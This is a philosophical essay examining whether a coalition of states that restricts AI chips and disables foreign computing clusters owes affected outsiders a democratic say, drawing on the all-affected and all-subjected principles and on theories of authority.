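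Arrhenius answers that the all-affected principle never required the woman and her suitors to vote. She has so much at stake that she should have a veto. The suitors may have the lesser influence of sending her flowers and poems, which she can ignore or tell them to stop sending.

Warren would limit the principle to basic interests in developing one's abilities and governing one's own life. This probably excludes the case of Sherlock's £500, but *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle* points out that it doesn't exclude the case of the suitors, since a man surely has such an interest in marrying the person he loves.

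The standard reply is that the principle applies only within the limits of people's rights. The woman has the right to decide whom she marries, so the suitors' disappointment gives them no say. Valentini doubts that even this restricted principle is a general rule. A university might let a whole department, a small committee, or a committee that includes outside experts choose a new lecturer. Each option seems acceptable, but only a vote by the whole department fits the principle reasonably well.

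A coalition could use the standard reply and argue that stopping dangerous AI is within its rights, so being affected gives outsiders no more of a say than the suitors had. This argument is more convincing for some parts of the order than for others.

The comparison with refusing a marriage proposal works best for the refusal to sell chips, since people may normally keep what they own and states have long controlled their exports. But a rejected suitor can look for someone else to marry, while a hospital outside the coalition has nowhere else to buy chips. The members' ban is like an agreement among all the chemists in a town not to serve a particular street. It is also a government decision rather than a private one, since a chipmaker might be happy to supply the hospital if its government allowed it. And export policy protects nothing as intimate as a woman's choice of whom to marry.

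When the coalition disables the engineer's cluster, the roles are reversed. The machines belong to her and her government lets her use them. The coalition's citizens say her choice affects them, so if anybody in this case resembles the suitors, they do.

They have a much better argument than the suitors, because nobody has a right to expose other people to a serious risk of death. *Defining the demos* proposes shifting the debate in this direction, by asking less about who makes a decision and more about what any group may do. Neither a person nor a demos is normally free to injure others. So the coalition, like the stranger who stops the arsonist, needs no vote from the staff of a laboratory that is about to release something deadly.

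The same limit applies to the coalition. If its members kept building AI that might kill people everywhere, a vote at home would not entitle them to impose that risk on the rest of the world.

Appealing to rights helps least where the order could reasonably have taken several forms. Neither the coalition nor the engineer had a prior right to a limit of sixteen chips, or of thirty-two or sixty-four. Someone has to choose a number, and we can't work out who should from the danger alone. If outsiders have a claim to take part in any decision, it is most likely to be one like this.

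Supporters of a security order can use the all-affected principle too. A laboratory racing to build superintelligence may be risking everyone's life, and at present a few executives can decide to go ahead. This is a strong argument for letting a wider public make such decisions. But everyone in the world is affected, and the coalition's citizens are a small minority of them.

### Taking outsiders into account

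Valentini thinks much of the confusion comes from failing to separate who should make a decision, how they should make it and what they should decide. A course's lecturer normally sets the exam. She should consider what she taught and what her students can fairly be expected to know, and the exam should be neither too easy nor too hard. The exam matters most to the students, which affects how she should write it but doesn't give them a right to write it themselves.

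She argues that being affected usually bears more on how a decision should be made than on who should make it. In her example, a woman choosing between suitors should be sensitive to the feelings of the ones she turns down. Lagerspetz similarly writes that the United States government may affect him more than his own does, but that this gives him no right to take part in American politics, though it may give that government a duty to take some account of his interests.

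Even this weaker duty would require a lot of work from the coalition. Before banning all sales, it would have to find out which hospitals depended on its chips and consider whether to exempt small medical orders. Before setting the limit at sixteen, it would have to count the legitimate clusters that each possible limit would close and consider whether the extra safety was worth closing them. It would have to study what happens to a local grid when a data centre shuts down suddenly. And it could not treat an outsider's loss as unimportant on the ground that she would never vote in a member's election.

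The coalition could do all of this without speaking to any outsiders. It might use AI systems to estimate how each rule would affect people in every country. Even if the estimates were quite good, many people would still feel that something was missing. Lagerspetz thinks that a decision that significantly affects someone's life normally gives her a right to be heard. Depending on the setting, this could include a right to be informed and consulted, to appeal, to sue or to demand that the decision-makers reconsider. An engineer with that right could tell the coalition that its estimate of her cluster was wrong, and it would have to answer her.

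Decision-makers don't have to weigh every interest their decision affects. Valentini notes that people choosing a lecturer should treat the candidates fairly but shouldn't appoint someone because he badly needs the job, since this would defeat the purpose of the appointment. Similarly, the coalition need not weigh a weapon-maker's interest in finishing his weapon.

What outsiders can demand also depends on what is feasible. Valentini, an Italian citizen who lived in Britain for years, could not vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union or in that year's American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, but felt more wronged by her exclusion from the British vote. This was partly, she explains, because Britain could easily have included long-term residents from the European Union, whereas a world vote for the American president would have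 been unworkable. A coalition could likewise argue that it would be unworkable to hold a world referendum before an urgent decision, but that would be a poor reason for ignoring a hospital that had written to ask for two chips.

### People who have not been born

A security order might last for generations. Roughly 130 million children are born each year, so after thirty years nearly four billion people would have been born since the coalition's original vote, many of them in member countries.

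Lagerspetz leaves future people out of the all-affected principle because they can't act politically now. A government could appoint someone to speak for them, but he doesn't regard this as participation because they could neither choose nor dismiss that person. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that leaving out people who will live several generations from now doesn't breach the principle, because we cannot affect them.

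The best-known argument that the order would not make future people worse off rests on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A worldwide security order would change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. After a century or two, almost no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that the order made them worse off, because their alternative was not to exist.

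Even if this is right, it covers only the decision to set the order up. Suppose an engineer is born in 2140 and the coalition reviews its sixteen-chip limit in 2170. By then she exists, has a stake in the result and can say what she thinks. So future people could have a say once they are alive, provided the coalition leaves the order open to change. The coalition would deny them that say if it handed enforcement to AI systems that no later government could switch off.

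Supporters might answer that without the order there may be no future people at all. This is an excellent reason to prevent the catastrophe, but it applies equally to any other body that could prevent it, so it doesn't show that the coalition's voters are the right people to decide how to do so.

### What the four outsiders could claim

The patient may have more at stake in the ban on sales than almost any voter in the coalition. On Arrhenius's view, she should therefore have some influence over it, particularly over exemptions for medicine. If the coalition has the right to refuse to sell, she probably has only a weaker claim to have it consider her case and hear from her hospital. She doesn't have a claim to the chips themselves, since the coalition might follow a fair procedure, consider her needs carefully and still refuse.

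The engineer has a large stake in a limit that could easily have been different. She also bought her machines before the coalition existed, expecting to keep using them. Valentini finds something similar in the British referendum, since people had moved to Britain under terms that a vote without them could change. Besides affecting the engineer's interests, the coalition has given her a rule to follow. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection to a law as one way of being affected, while other theorists regard it as a separate ground for a say.

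The all-affected principle serves the resident badly. Arrhenius suggests that people's influence should perhaps match the probability that a decision will affect them. Her risk before the accident was small, so she would have had very little influence. Afterwards she had already lost three days of heat and light, and a vote would have come too late. People who live near foreign data centres have a stronger claim as a group, because some of them will almost certainly suffer from a mistake, even though nobody knows which. They could demand stricter checks before a shutdown and a promise of compensation after a wrongful one.

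Lagerspetz thinks it clear that only harm can give someone a right to take part, so on his view the dissident has no claim, because the order helps her. Bengtson, by contrast, argues in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* that the principle should include people who stand to gain, whether it exists to protect people's interests or to let them govern themselves.

Bengtson seems to be right. Suppose the order is in force and the coalition considers selling chips to the dissident's government in return for a trade deal. The dissident would stand to lose her protection, so even Lagerspetz could give her a claim to be heard. It would be odd if she could object to ending the ban but had no standing to support introducing it, since her protection is at stake in both decisions.

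If outsiders had a say, some would use it to support the order. But the coalition can't treat the dissident's gain as her vote. She may welcome a ban on the chips that would be used to read her messages but object to the coalition's monitoring of her country, and nobody in the coalition has asked her.

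## Are outsiders subjected to the order, or only affected by it?

Theorists who think the all-affected principle includes too many people often prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision. The all-subjected principle leaves out the old baker, which seems right, because his new rival hasn't threatened him or given him an order.

Miller thinks that being subjected to a government also explains better than being affected by it why people should have a say. A government makes many laws for the people under it and backs them with force, so it shapes what they can do with their lives and may come to dominate them. Being able to speak and vote protects them, though never completely. He concedes that the subjection principle is sometimes too narrow. If his residents' association decided to plant trees and repaint buildings, he would expect to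 give his views, although the association would not be subjecting him to anything.

*Who Should Decide?* distinguishes two meanings of "subjection." On the coercion reading, a person is subject to whoever forces her to act in certain ways by threatening sanctions. On the command reading, she is subject to whoever commands her and claims authority in doing so, whether or not she has a duty to obey.

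A state normally coerces and commands everyone in its territory, so the choice of reading rarely matters there. Elsewhere, coercion and command can occur separately. A mugger coerces his victim but claims no authority over her. If the neighbourhood watch put up a sign banning walking after eleven but never patrolled, it would command the woman from another part of town without coercing her. If the volunteers instead locked a gate across the road at eleven and put up no sign, they would stop her more reliably than a sign could, without commanding or threatening her.

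### Abizadeh's argument about borders

The best-known argument that foreigners deserve a say because a state coerces them is about immigration. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues as follows:

1. A democratic state must justify its coercive use of political power to everyone over whom it exercises that power.
2. A state that controls its borders exercises coercive power over foreigners as well as its own members.
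3. So it must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as members.

He uses "justify" to mean that the people concerned must be able to take part in the political process that decides how the state uses its power, on terms that respect them as free and equal. Good reasons alone are not enough. Laws that served everyone's interests would still fail this test if an enlightened autocrat had issued them. A coalition would also fail it if it relied on AI estimates of outsiders' needs and never asked them.

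The first premise rests on the value of autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Abizadeh thinks an autonomous person needs certain mental capacities, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from other people's will. He thinks coercion always invades independence, even when it leaves the capacities and options intact. For example, a slave with a generous master may have many good options but is still subject to her master's will.

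Abizadeh takes "everyone" in the first premise to mean all persons, not only citizens, and he expects opponents to resist him mainly on this point. If he is right, the first premise isn't specific to borders, so a critic of the coalition can apply the argument to a security order by replacing the second premise with the claim that the order coerces outsiders.

The coalition could object that democracy is a way for a particular people to govern itself, so outsiders have no democratic claim on the coalition. Abizadeh replies that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of who the people are. He adds that drawing a line between members and non-members itself exercises power over the non-members, whose views a bounded demos claims it may ignore.

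This is a good reply to someone who thinks outsiders are owed nothing. It works less well against someone who thinks democracy is valuable mainly as a relationship between people who share many institutions over a lifetime. She could agree that the coalition must justify its order to outsiders and still think sound reasons and fair treatment would be enough.

Abizadeh would let a state control its own border if global democratic institutions had delegated that control to it, so he does not demand a world vote on every border. He would also give a larger say to foreigners with more at stake. But a coalition authorised only by its own voters would not meet even this weaker requirement of delegation.

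### Who counts as coerced?

Abizadeh distinguishes between actually coercing someone and subjecting her to coercion. American border controls actually coerce a Mexican whom guards turn back and another who stays at home because she fears arrest. They do not actually coerce a third who crosses undetected or a fourth who never wanted to go, but they still subject both to coercion. On his account, the United States owes all four a justification because it has threatened them all with force.

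We can sort outsiders in the same way. The coalition disables the flood engineer's forty chips. A company in the next town stops at sixteen chips to avoid trouble, a smuggler runs a cluster that nobody finds, and a shepherd has never wanted a computer. If the order threatens force, all four are subject to coercion, along with everyone else outside the coalition. People who chose the all-subjected principle because it seemed narrow would then have gained very little.

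However, the order does not obviously threaten force. Abizadeh defines physical force as acting on a person's body or restricting the space in which it can move, and switching off a chip from another continent does neither. He would also count a threat as coercive if it left someone with too few valuable options, or removed one that was fundamental to her personal projects. The engineer might argue that her flood forecasts are such an option, but a company that used its chips to target advertisements would have more difficulty making that argument.

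So the answer depends largely on what the coalition would do if an owner kept repairing the machines. If it would eventually send soldiers to the site, it is threatening physical force, and the owner is clearly subjected to the order. If it would only keep switching the machines off, the case remains uncertain.

### Prevention and coercion

Miller, in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), denies that border controls coerce people in a way that entitles them to take part in making the rules. He understands coercion as forcing someone into a particular course of action, and prevention as stopping her from doing one particular thing. Mendoza, in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (2020), summarises the view as holding that prevention leaves other options open. A law that makes people pay taxes coerces them, whereas a guard who turns a traveller away only prevents her from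 entering one country. Miller makes an exception for prevention that leaves someone without an adequate range of options.

Much of the security order would count as prevention on this view. The engineer can't run forty chips without a licence, but she can run sixteen, apply for a licence or find other work. Requiring every owner of a large computing site to register it and admit inspectors would be closer to coercion, because owners would have to take particular actions. If the ban on sales kept a whole country from modern medicine and industry for decades, its people might fall under Miller's exception.

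*Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010), a reply published the same year, takes up Miller's examples. In one, Jane tells Peter that she won't come to dinner if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant. Abizadeh agrees with Miller that she has ruled out one option, eating there with her, but hasn't coerced him. Abizadeh then supposes that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes there. She is surely coercing him, even though he can still eat anywhere else in town.

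Peter can avoid the punishment by eating elsewhere, but he can't avoid the threat, which is already affecting what he does. Miller himself made this point in 1989 against the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had claimed that general laws don't coerce people who can avoid breaking them.

Like Valentini in her example of the flat, Miller says that he and the police may keep an obnoxious neighbour out of his house without first giving him a democratic justification. Abizadeh accepts this, but says that democracy applies to making laws, not to each use of them. The neighbour therefore has a claim to take part in making the law on when householders may use force, but not to vote on whether Miller may keep him out. Similarly, the coalition could disable a cluster without polling its owner, but she might still have a claim to help set the limit.

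Miller's position would also have awkward results within a state. Most criminal law and much property law consists of prohibitions. If prohibitions needed no democratic justification, a government could apparently deny half its citizens a vote on the criminal law, provided that it left them enough other options.

Abizadeh's argument seems stronger. His usage is also closer to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, which defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. But it doesn't follow that everyone whom a state threatens, however remotely, should have a vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that state coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist in Paris for the weekend has to obey French law, but hardly anyone thinks she should vote in French elections.

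This limit would exclude many foreigners from decisions about borders, but it wouldn't help the coalition much. A woman who can't enter France can usually carry on with her life at home, whereas the coalition disables the engineer's machines in the place where she lives. She never chose to come under the coalition's rules, she can't leave the territory they cover, and they have no end date.

### Laws that reach across borders

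Most laws don't address foreigners. Abizadeh gives the example of a Nigerian law against gay sex in Nigeria, which doesn't threaten an American who stays in the United States. The exceptions he mentions include the American Helms–Burton Act of 1996, which threatened foreign companies that traded with Cuba, and a Belgian law of 1993 that let Belgian courts try atrocities committed abroad by non-Belgians against non-Belgians. He thinks states must justify such laws to outsiders, just as they must justify border controls. A sixteen-chip limit that applied everywhere would clearly be a law of this kind.

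Abizadeh thought these laws were rare. Goodin argued in 2016 that they are so common that people who relied on the all-subjected principle to keep electorates roughly as they are would be "sorely disappointed". As Miller reports the argument, states now outlaw activities such as terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur, and sometimes take steps to enforce these laws abroad. Nearly anyone might therefore be subject to the laws of several foreign states and have a claim to take part in making them.

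A state doesn't necessarily break international law by legislating in this way. Ryngaert explains in a handbook on extraterritoriality that a state's power to apply its laws is primarily territorial but may sometimes extend further. But *Extraterritoriality's Empire* argues that each national polity has a right to determine the laws that govern it within its own territory, and that foreign lawmakers violate this right when they subject a people to norms it has not freely endorsed. On this view, the coalition wrongs the engineer's country as well as the engineer, and giving her a vote in the coalition might not put this right.

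Miller doubts that Goodin's examples involve the kind of subjection that matters. Few people outside the United States knew that its government could charge them with certain crimes committed abroad. He thinks someone has a claim to inclusion only if subjection actually shapes her life, by protecting some of her options and closing off others. If so, the engineer has a claim and the shepherd probably doesn't, although the same rule applies to both.

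That result is sensible, but it makes subjection look a lot like being affected. Valentini raises this worry using the example of theft. British law threatens to punish people who steal in Britain, and American law threatens to punish people who steal in America. She thinks both threats applied to her while she lived in Britain. She was extremely unlikely to steal in either country, and the only difference was that British law was more likely to affect her.

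Abizadeh would probably reject this example, as he did the Nigerian one, because a law against theft in America doesn't address people in Britain. But Valentini's point holds for the security order, which does address people everywhere. The coalition tells the engineer and the shepherd the same thing, so if her claim is stronger than his, it must be because of how the rule affects her.

### Should subjection be the test at all?

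Valentini has wider doubts about both readings. A teacher claims authority over her pupils when she sets an exam or tells them to stay in their seats, but it would be absurd to require their help in making these decisions. So the mere fact that someone claims authority over people doesn't show that those people should share in using it.

The coalition is in a weaker position than the teacher. She works under education laws that the pupils' parents can vote to change, and that the pupils can vote on when they grow up. The engineer will not gain a vote in the coalition just by getting older.

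Coercing people doesn't always require giving them a say, either. Valentini points out that people may use coercion to protect rights, and that many rights exist before anyone votes on them. A defender of the all-subjected principle could answer that people reasonably disagree about the details of some rights, so the people who will be coerced should help settle them. The sixteen-chip limit is a good example, since the danger alone doesn't determine the number.

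Valentini doubts whether outvoted minorities keep their autonomy, and she also answers that coercion may not be special. Coercion bends people's will, but other decisions can reduce their options just as drastically. The coalition might harm the patient more by refusing to sell two chips to a hospital than it harms the engineer by disabling forty. It would be strange if the engineer had a strong claim to a say and the patient had none, only because nobody had threatened the patient.

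Valentini thinks there can be good reasons to include people who face coercion, such as expressing their equal status, but she denies that these reasons establish a general rule. Goodin and Arrhenius also find serious difficulties in even the best account of being subject to the law, so they treat subjection as one way of being affected.

Honohan (2014), in *Domination and migration*, considers the exchange between Abizadeh and Miller and suggests asking who has unchecked power over whom, instead of looking for threats and commands. She draws on Philip Pettit and other philosophers, who think that being free means not being under someone else's arbitrary power, meaning power that is unchecked. On this view, a slave whose master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The slave has to live carefully and stay on good terms with him.

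Domination comes in degrees. According to Honohan, it is more intense when the interference could be more severe, would be easier to carry out, or faces fewer obstacles, and more extensive when it covers more of a person's life. On this view, a state's power to exclude people dominates would-be migrants more than people with no thought of moving. We could likewise say that the coalition dominates the engineer more than the shepherd without deciding that one is subject to it and the other isn't.

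Honohan also proposes a different remedy, in which states would put border controls under higher legal regulation, give migrants a secure legal status and let them contest policies and decisions. States wouldn't have to open their borders or justify the controls democratically to the whole world. Under this remedy, the coalition would accept published rules that it couldn't change at will, and let outsiders challenge both the rules and particular shutdowns. Abizadeh says his own condition of independence closely resembles non-domination, but he still thinks people should take part in making the laws that coerce them.

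### How the tests apply to three measures

The table applies these tests to the people outside the coalition, not to the companies inside it.

| Measure | Coercion, as Abizadeh understands it | Coercion, as Miller understands it | Command | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip denial | No, unless the coalition threatens resellers abroad | Probably not, unless people have too few options left | No, because the ban addresses members' own companies | Yes, if the coalition can cut off supplies as it pleases |
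| Automated monitoring | Yes, if the watchers are ready to use force | No, unless owners have to register or report | Only if owners have to register or report | Yes, if nothing checks what the coalition does with the information |
| Remote disabling | Yes, if force stands behind it; otherwise unclear | No, unless people have too few options left | Yes with a published limit, no with a silent switch | Yes, unless outsiders can contest the rules and the shutdowns |

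Chip denial is the least coercive measure, though it may do the most damage. The coalition gives orders only to its own chipmakers. It would subject an outsider to coercion or command only if it went further, for example by threatening a trader in a neutral country who resold chips. That trader would be in much the same position as the foreign companies that faced penalties for dealing with Cuba.

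On the domination test, the refusal to sell looks more serious. If the coalition controls nearly all the chips and can change its mind at any time, the hospital depends on its goodwill. The government that runs the hospital does too, and it might stop criticising the coalition for fear of losing next year's supply. The coalition could reduce this dependence by promising medical chips under fixed conditions and letting an independent body hear complaints, even if most exports remained illegal.

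Monitoring alone forces nobody to do anything, but Abizadeh counts it as part of coercion when agents watch people and stand ready to use force against violators. He calls this "invigilation", a term he takes from Pettit. An armed guard who follows a shopper around is invigilating her, even if she never steals anything. The coalition's satellites are like the guard if the coalition would send soldiers to a site they flagged, and more like an ordinary security camera if it would only write to the owner's government.

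Remote disabling produces the most disagreement. For Miller, the coalition is preventing one activity. Abizadeh would ask what force backs the switch and how much the engineer needed her machines. The command reading depends on whether the coalition told anyone about the limit, which seems much less important.

### Control without threats or commands

Suppose the coalition builds its limit into every new chip. When an owner connects a seventeenth chip, the cluster doesn't start unless the coalition sends an electronic key. The coalition publishes no rule and threatens no penalty, and its officials never learn who she is. She isn't subject to the coalition on either of the two readings in *Who Should Decide?*, because nobody has threatened her or told her what to do.

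Yet the coalition controls this owner more completely than a legislature could by criminalizing large clusters. If a river were rising and the government's forecasts had failed, she could break a criminal law by running forty chips overnight, then explain herself to a judge. She could also break it openly as a protest, or persuade the local police to leave her alone. A chip that won't start gives her none of these choices. It physically stops her, as the volunteers' locked gate would, but she can't avoid it by going elsewhere.

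This difficulty is an inference from definitions that theorists developed for laws and borders, not for chips. It matters because automated enforcement would probably move in this direction. A coalition that wanted to avoid owing outsiders a say could withdraw its published limit, install a silent switch that made disobedience impossible, and claim that it no longer subjected anyone to anything. Replacing the limit with the switch would improve the coalition's standing under the all-subjected principle.

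Abizadeh avoids part of the problem because he counts as coercion both threats and acts that directly take away an option someone would otherwise have had, as when the police hold a man back. He later added that a secret directive can subject people to coercion as much as a published law, if it authorises a standing force to act against them. So on his account the coalition couldn't avoid the charge of coercion by keeping its order secret. But his clear cases all involve physical force, and the chip uses none. He leaves open whether other ways of stopping people in advance are coercive too.

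It seems too broad to fill this gap by saying that anyone who deliberately makes an act impossible coerces the people who might have done it. A company that makes a car with a top speed of 120 miles an hour isn't coercing people who would like to drive at 150. The engineer has a clearer complaint about her forty old chips, which worked until the coalition disabled them. To judge a complaint about new chips, we would first have to decide what she was entitled to buy.

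Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks that democratic theory should be concerned with social power more than coercion. He defines social power as the ability to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't because of beliefs that people share. This fits a judge or a police officer, whom people obey partly because they accept the office, better than it fits the chip, which will stay off whatever its owner believes. But the coalition can withhold the key only because its engineers and officials accept its instructions, so there is still social power within the coalition, even if the owner never encounters it.

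Non-domination deals with the silent switch better than any of these. A master dominates his slave without needing to threaten him, and the coalition dominates the owner if it can withhold the key whenever it likes, even while her cluster is running. A farmer whose neighbour controls the only sluice on the river is in a similar position, even in a wet year when he has all the water he wants.

The test also has problems. A coalition with a large lead in AI could interfere with outsiders in many ways before it adopted any security order, so it might dominate them simply by being so powerful. Honohan accepts that domination is widespread and that we can often only reduce it. Supporters of the order could add that it protects people from domination by others. The dissident is already under the arbitrary power of her government, and a laboratory that could release something deadly has a kind of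 unchecked power over everybody. If the order weakened both and were bound by firm legal limits, it might reduce domination overall.

The domination test supports rules that bind the coalition and a body outside its control that can overrule it, but the test does not show that outsiders should vote on the order.

The chip could also have no key, if the factory etched the limit into the circuit so that not even the coalition could lift it. The coalition could then no longer play favourites or punish a critic by withholding permission, and in that respect the owner would be safer from its arbitrary will. But somebody still chose the number sixteen, and the owner had no way to contest it, before or after the factory made the chip. If the river rose and the coalition agreed that she should run all forty, it still couldn't lift the limit.

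## Can a vote inside the coalition create duties for people outside it?

Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, but a Swiss woman driving in 1960 still had a duty to stop at red lights. People can have a duty to follow a rule even when its makers wrongly gave them no say in it. So even if the engineer should have had a say in the coalition's limit, she might still have a duty to keep to sixteen chips because the coalition chose that number.

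If she has this duty, something must explain it. The coalition's leaders would cite their referendum. The main theories of authority offer other explanations, some of which apply to people who never voted or agreed to anything.

### What voters can hand over

The leaders' simplest argument is that their voters delegated authority to them. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that states get their powers in roughly this way. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) explains that, on Locke's view, people consent to transfer some of their rights to a society, which then entrusts those rights to a government.

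People can only transfer rights that they have. Each of the coalition's voters has a right to defend herself and others against someone who is about to release a deadly virus, and she may ask the coalition to do it for her. But no voter has a right to limit how many chips a stranger abroad can run, so 600 million of them can't give the coalition that right by voting.

Locke drew this conclusion about foreigners. In his *Second Treatise*, he wrote that the lawmakers of England, France or Holland are, to a Native American, "men without authority". He argued that any right they have to punish him for a crime must be the right everyone has to punish breaches of the natural moral law. Locke also thought that people could form a state without asking their neighbours, "because it injures not the freedom of the rest". The coalition's vote, however, takes away the engineer's freedom to run forty chips.

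The voters' right of defence could cover risks as well as attacks. If a laboratory's work may well kill them, they can stop it before it does. But stopping it gives them no authority, just as stopping the arsonist gave the stranger none.

A critic could object that delegation explains too little. No individual may tax his neighbour, yet most people think a state may tax its citizens, so states seem to have powers that nobody transferred to them. Simmons accepts the awkward conclusion that a state may not demand anything from unwilling inhabitants that one person couldn't demand from another. If states do have extra powers, as most people would rather say, those powers come from something other than the voters' rights, and the coalition still has to explain what gives it such a power over the engineer.

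### Useful institutions and their authority

The coalition might appeal instead to how much good it does. Simmons argues that an institution can do a great deal of good without having authority over a particular person. In his view, we justify a kind of state by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. But we have to look at how a particular state has dealt with someone to show that it has authority over her, which he calls "legitimacy".

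He compares states with businesses. A company may be efficient and charitable and have delighted customers, but that doesn't entitle it to enrol you and bill you without your consent or some other dealings with you that normally create an obligation. So the same order could have authority over a citizen who freely agreed to it but not over the engineer. The order may make her safer, but she couldn't decline that safety, and doing people an unrequested favour doesn't normally give you a right to command them.

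This argument may also undermine states' authority over their own citizens. Few people consented to their own state either, and Simmons believes that no existing state has authority over even a majority of its subjects. On his view, the 400 million citizens who voted against the order are in much the same position as the engineer. Someone who thinks that a Canadian must obey Canadian law however she voted needs a different theory, which might also cover the engineer.

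Simmons's view also allows the coalition to do more than his argument first suggests. He thinks anyone may do certain things in a crisis, such as pushing away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp an overloaded lifeboat. He also thinks that even the Nazi government was justified in punishing rapists, although it had no right to rule. The coalition could likewise argue that it is justified in shutting down a dangerous laboratory, even if it has no right to rule the people who run it.

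He also accepts that someone has a duty to obey a state if joining it is the only way she can fulfil another moral duty. He doubts that this happens often, because a state can protect people even if some of their neighbours decline to take part. Dangerous AI may be an exception, since a single laboratory that declined could kill everyone. Its staff might have to accept a common rule to avoid exposing other people to that risk. But their duty would come from the danger they pose, and the engineer can avoid posing it by running only flood forecasts.

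### Can many states have a unilateral will?

Immanuel Kant thought that a law's merits do not determine who may impose it. In his "Doctrine of Right" (1797, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*), he argued that a unilateral will cannot be a coercive law for everyone.

Suppose two farmers sincerely claim the same field. If the stronger one fences it off, the other has to live by his neighbour's opinion, even if that opinion is correct. Kant's solution is a public authority that acts for both of them. But Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, points out that a person or group still has to formulate, apply and enforce the law, and makes a choice each time. Unless that choice counts as the choice of everyone under the law, one party is still imposing its will on another.

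Kant wrote that when two people agree with each other, their will is still unilateral towards everyone else. If two of the three farmers who share a well agree to ration the third's water, the third is as subject to their will as he would be to the will of one farmer acting alone. Likewise, adding states to a coalition of thirty democracies makes its will common to more people, but that will is still unilateral towards the engineer, who is outside the coalition.

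Kant's theory also gives the coalition a good reply. He thought that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty to leave the state of nature, where no common law exists, and may compel one another to leave it. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, explains that this duty starts with near neighbours, whose conflicts are the most frequent and dangerous, and extends as people come into conflict over greater distances. For this purpose, a laboratory that could kill people on another continent counts as a neighbour to everyone. The coalition might therefore claim a right to bring the engineer under common rules.

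But Kant allows people to compel someone to enter a legal order "together with" them. If the coalition made the engineer join but let only its own citizens make the laws, it would still be subjecting her to its own will. Kant is also more cautious about compelling states, because they already have laws. In *Perpetual Peace* he hopes they will join a federation voluntarily.

Simmons doubts that Kant's argument applies even to individuals, if they respect other people's rights. When everyone else already has a secure society, one harmless person who stays out hardly injures them. His objection fits the engineer well, but not a laboratory racing to build superintelligence.

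### Authority without agreement

Other philosophers think that someone can have authority over people who never agreed to it. The best-known such view is Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis. As Himma explains it in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have reason to do if they follow its directives than if they follow their own judgement. A pilot landing in fog does better to follow the controller's instructions than to trust her eyes, even if she has never been to the controller's country before.

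Everyone has a strong reason not to help cause a catastrophe, and the coalition may well know better than people outside it how to avoid one. It has the best AI systems and can compare thousands of sites, while the head of a laboratory sees only one and has a financial and reputational motive to believe it is safe. If she would take fewer terrible risks by keeping to the coalition's limits than by trusting her own judgment, on Raz's view the coalition has authority over her in this matter, wherever she lives.

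The engineer is different because she knows what her chips are doing and the coalition doesn't. Raz thought that a government's authority could vary from person to person. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to it on the safety of drugs, and that a villager who had lived beside a river all his life might not be subject to it on how to look after the river. If the engineer obeys, she prevents no danger, since she was never going to create one, and the towns downstream lose some of their forecasts.

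She shouldn't be too confident about this. Reckless people also think they know what they are doing, and every harmless cluster above the limit is one more site the coalition has to rule out when it looks for dangerous ones. Both points give her a reason to keep to a common limit, or at least to let someone trustworthy inspect her machines. But she would have that reason whoever had set the limit, as long as other people were keeping to it.

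Under Raz's thesis, the vote contributes almost nothing to the coalition's authority. If a committee appointed by a dictator were better at recognising dangerous training runs, the committee would have authority, even over the coalition's voters.

Many people think the thesis leaves something out. A man's sister may be much better with money than him, but she has no authority over his bank account. The American philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best is in charge. Raz could answer that his thesis applies only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself, a condition more plausibly met in a pandemic than with a bank account. Himma also distinguishes two things the thesis might show: that someone has a good practical reason to accept an authority, and that a state is morally legitimate. The engineer might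 have good reason to take the coalition's advice, as she would take a doctor's, without having a duty to obey the coalition.

Estlund's own theory, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), starts from consent but doesn't require anyone to give it. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger after a plane crash to do as she says so that they can help the injured, and he refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger was wrong to refuse her authority, so the refusal doesn't release him and he has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

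The coalition's leaders could describe their order in the same way. Suppose the danger is real and close, the order would greatly reduce it, and nobody else could set one up in time. Most people would not have to do anything, and the engineer would have to apply for a licence. When the alternative may be everyone's death, including her own, refusing the coalition's direction looks at least as bad as refusing to help the flight attendant.

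This would be hard to answer in an emergency of that kind. But the passenger can see the wreckage, and the attendant needs him for an hour or two. If she were still giving him orders in the hotel a week later, he could refuse with a clear conscience. The coalition's order has no end date, and the engineer can't appeal its decisions. Perhaps she would be wrong to reject every common rule, but that doesn't make her wrong to reject this one if the coalition could have offered her a rule that expired after two years and an independent body to hear her case.

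Treating a wrongful refusal as consent is also odd. A rich man who ought to pledge money to famine relief but refuses has behaved badly, but the charity can't collect money he never pledged. Perhaps the passenger simply has a duty to help the injured, and the attendant is telling him how. In that case the attendant, whom the airline hired and nobody on board elected, gets her authority from the emergency and her ability to organise the rescue.

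### How large is the risk?

Raz's and Estlund's theories support the coalition's claim only if the danger is large, and informed people disagree enormously about how large it is. If the order removed a one-in-ten chance that everyone would die, it would save 820 million lives on average, but if the chance were one in ten million, it would save 820, fewer than die on the world's roads in a day. An outsider who refused to cooperate would deserve serious blame in the first case, but in the second it would be hard to blame her for objecting to worldwide monitoring.

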